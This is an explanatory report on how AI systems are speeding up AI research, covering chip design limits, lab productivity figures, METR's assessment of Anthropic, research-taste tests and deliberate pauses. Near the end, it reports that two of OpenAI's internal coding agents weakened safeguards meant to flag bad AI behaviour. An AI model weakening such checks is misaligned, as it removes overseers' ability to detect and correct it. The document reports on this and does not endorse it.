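Cutting chip design from two years to two weeks would make it 48 times as fast, but the whole project would finish less than twice as fast. This comparison overstates the gain, because Redwood's two weeks didn't include a layout for manufacture. If the project ends when the first systems are installed, about 13 months after tape-out, the limit on the overall speedup rises to about 2.8 times. With either endpoint, manufacturing and deployment are the bottleneck once design takes less than a year.

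AI can shorten some of the later work. Engineers spent only about three months testing Jalapeño chips before OpenAI published results, and AI helped them write the software. Better verification could also make a second version unnecessary. But the first packaged chips took about six months to arrive, and a faster designer could do little in that time except work on the next chip.

Factories also limit how many chips a company can get. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and building a new factory takes years. Futurum identifies advanced packaging as the main shortage for chips like Jalapeño, because Google, Meta and others compete for the same production lines. Designers can get more usable chips from a limited factory by raising yield, the share of chips that work. OpenAI, for example, included spare circuits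 so that it can use some chips with defects.

New manufacturing processes take even longer. Intel's early customers had a preliminary design kit (the files that describe what the factory can make) for its 18A process by September 2022. Intel released the final kit in July 2024 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. Chip designers had no control over most of the 40 months between the preliminary kit and the launch.

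Better designs can still raise output when factories or power supplies are the limit. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's data centres are limited more by electricity than by money or floor space. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt lets the company run 1.5 times as much AI on the same supply. Cheaper design could also justify building specialised chips that would once have sold too few copies to cover their costs.

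Companies can start designing a new chip before the last one is in use, so new chips may arrive more often than every three or four years, but the feedback from one chip to the design of later ones doesn't speed up as much. By August 2026 OpenAI's second chip was "deep in development" and the company had begun planning a third, but it had not yet installed the first, Jalapeño. AI running on other companies' chips must therefore have done nearly all the AI work on the second chip, and Jalapeño systems may not be able to help much with design until the third.

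## AI systems in AI research, 2025 to 2026

A new AI model can help develop the next one as soon as its developers have trained and tested it, whereas a new chip must be manufactured before it can help design its successor. AI software can therefore go through a cycle of improvement in months. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their newest models for much of the research on later ones, and both had begun to publish figures on how much work the models did. By then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether progress had sped up.

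### Whether the AI researcher has to come first

People disagree about whether a system able to do AI research must exist before progress speeds up. Good argued in 1965 that the machine would come first and the intelligence explosion would follow. Yudkowsky took a similar view in the 2008 dispute, as he thought that better computers for human engineers created only a weak feedback loop. A newer version of this view is based on judgement, because people still choose which problems to work on. If that choice matters most, an AI system that does everything else is a capable assistant but can't drive progress by itself. Anthropic calls this a natural objection to its own evidence.

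Others expect AI that can do only part of the research to speed up progress toward AI that can do all of it. In May, METR (2026) faulted Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Anthropic has since argued, similarly, that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, researchers who handed over the other work could each direct much more of it, and the gains would still compound.

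In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

It is uncertain how much partial help from AI systems speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Partial help could also raise the pace of progress once, after which the pace stays constant. A measured speed-up would therefore show that progress can get faster before an automated AI researcher exists, but not that it can keep getting faster.

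### Why a share of the code is not a speed-up

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 Claude's share was over 80%. That is a large change in how engineers work, but the share of code a tool writes doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. Programming still takes time even though compilers generate all the machine instructions in most programs.

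Suppose a project takes ten days, and engineers spend three of them writing code. If Claude writes 80% of the lines and this saves 80% of the writing time, the project takes 7.6 days, which is about 1.3 times as fast. If someone then needs an extra day to review code that nobody on the team wrote, the project takes 8.6 days, which is less than 1.2 times as fast as the original.

Some of the new code also saves no time, because nobody would have written it by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable for users, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it wouldn't have assigned anyone to make them.

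In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring the share of AI research and development that AI does. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used to calculate the figure.

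| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines added to the main codebase |
| Work that Claude led, August 2026 | 26% | Research and development tasks, weighted by human working time |
| Staff estimate, March 2026 | About 4 times the output | What the median of 130 research staff thought they produced, compared with having no AI |
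| METR's estimate, October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Growth in test scores |

Anthropic thinks the staff estimate is somewhat too high, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come partly from Claude's help with the work that people still led.

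### OpenAI's task figures

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

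OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The 46% figure also covers only tasks that someone chose to delegate, so it is not the share of all research that agents could do.

A simple calculation shows what such rates could mean for a researcher's time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and that delegating it takes 45 minutes for writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of s, the expected human time in minutes is:

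45 + (1 − s) × 180

| Success rate | Expected human time | Speed compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 184 minutes | 0.98 times |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 142 minutes | 1.27 times |
| 25% (code for running models) | 180 minutes | 1 |
| 79% (monitoring training) | 83 minutes | 2.17 times |

With these invented times, the March agents would have saved the researcher no time, and the October agents would have saved a fifth of the researcher's time. The calculation tends to understate the savings, because a failed attempt may still be useful and a brief correction can often rescue it. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the agents save less if checking takes longer than 45 minutes.

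Time spent running agents is even less informative. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Taken literally, this means the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work with agents, so each person would do the work of 1.67 people. The 5.7 workdays of agent time would then add about two-thirds of a person's work. Respondents were guessing, and some might have given up more if pressed, but a day of agent time was probably worth far less than a day of a researcher's.

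### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress rather than the work that goes into it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

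The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation less likely.

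METR also had to work out how much of the change was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Its tentative estimate was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level:

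1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is a comparison of two periods, not a controlled experiment like the randomised trial Cunningham and colleagues proposed. Many of the tests also have clear answers, so the pace may not have doubled for work with vaguer goals.

Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

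Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it reported that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The uncertainty in all these numbers is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller speedup.

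Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when its models need stricter safeguards. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The evidence suggests that partial help from AI speeds up progress before AI leads most of the research. In August, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, yet the company's models were probably improving much faster than before. Further acceleration is less certain. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent it over the next year, but the parts Anthropic redacted include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

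### Choosing experiments

Better coding agents may not help much if a company is short of computing power for experiments, the issue in the dispute over Whitfill and Wu's estimates. An AI system that chose better experiments would need fewer of them, which could ease the shortage. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*.

They wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task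 became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed for a score / chip time the model needed for the same score

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that an expert needs 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

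The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. At the most recent rates, a year of progress would let a model reach the same result with a sixteenth of the chip time, but would raise its best result by only about 1.8 times. Saving chip time is valuable when chips are scarce, but it helps less when researchers are stuck because they need a better idea.

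Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed an existing recipe, combined known methods or modified one, and none contained a newly invented component. Nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this isn't evidence that people were more original. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for people or models to invent one.

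The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment this way. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, as is often the case in real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to confirm the drop, and the experts never attempted this harder version.

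The test also provides evidence on whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain of about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that each point must add about 15% to research effort for a loop to sustain its acceleration. The two figures are close, but the uncertainty in the 16% estimate runs from about 8% to 25%, and choosing experiments is only part of research effort. The test also measured small experiments run in sequence, whereas companies run many large ones at once.

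Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes the skill grows as fast in full-scale work as it did on a single chip.

### The slowest stages

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to train a larger model.

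To test this kind of judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next, and another copy of Claude compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in April 2026 did better than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. The models did better only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well.

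The division of labour between people and AI systems may be changing. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

People spend more time checking work as AI agents produce more of it. Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop". On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others. AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the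 bugs behind past failures of its website.

OpenAI thinks computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The median respondent in its survey would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep its agents, which suggests that respondents found computing power harder to spare than colleagues. OpenAI also expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Neither company has published enough to show which stage takes the longest.

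### Delaying the loop on purpose

A company can also deliberately lengthen the loop. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

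Researchers can continue with the previous model during the 14-day wait. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose a little more than one day of progress. They would lose more if each new model were much better at research than the last. If all research stopped during the wait, adding 14 days to a three-month cycle would slow the loop by about 13%.

The longer delay may also have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods.

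In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for training and experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that researchers shift computing power to other uses when new controls are introduced, so research continues even when work on one model is paused.

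Anthropic could still use the six weeks to fix security problems, so a small delay in capabilities is a poor measure of a pause's benefit. But if only one company pauses, competitors can catch up. Anthropic thinks such a pause mainly changes who is in front, and that a more useful one would require several companies in different countries to stop and check that the others had stopped. Checking would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

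Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November he proposed limits based on what models can do. Companies would agree on levels of pretraining loss, among other measurements, and not pass each level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and lower is better.

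Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss alone while its models became better AI researchers.

### Whether safety research speeds up too

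Ord is concerned that AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Suppose a company needs a year to make a new generation of models safe and a year to develop the next one. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, the next generation arrives after six months, but the safety work takes about nine.

AI agents may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because they do best when a computer can score the result. It is easier to score whether a model solves more problems than whether it will behave well in situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI accepts that it can't assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

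OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Anthropic has some evidence that this can work. It had Claude agents work on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000.

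That is a large improvement on a real safety problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment therefore supports both sides, because the agents did very well at raising a score but less well at producing something the company could use.

OpenAI has also moved people towards safety. Its measure of effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The increase came partly from new hires and staff who changed roles, so it doesn't show that AI made each researcher faster. Agents can also make safety problems worse. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

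### Whether "self-improvement" is the right name

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media after Anthropic published its figures on code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The word "self" is open to doubt because people at Anthropic and OpenAI set the goals, decide which results to trust and approve the training runs. The models also learn partly from text that people wrote, and they run on chips from factories that depend on thousands of other companies.

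Vinding's argument about Intel, that a company using its own products to improve them still depends on the whole economy, also applies here. On this view, calling the process self-improvement credits the model with work that people and machines elsewhere do. Yampolskiy's term "indirect recursive improvement", for cases where human scientists do the improving, may be more accurate for much of what happened in 2026.

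Anthropic partly agrees, since by its own definition it hasn't reached recursive self-improvement. It disagrees about how much the remaining human work matters. In its view, ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI already does much of that work.

A feedback loop can also be strong while relying on outside inputs. For example, AI could double researchers' rate of progress even if the chips came from elsewhere. But those inputs can still limit the speedup, as in Amdahl's law. To raise that limit, AI would have to take over more of the work that people still do, and there would have to be enough chips, electricity and useful data to support the faster research.
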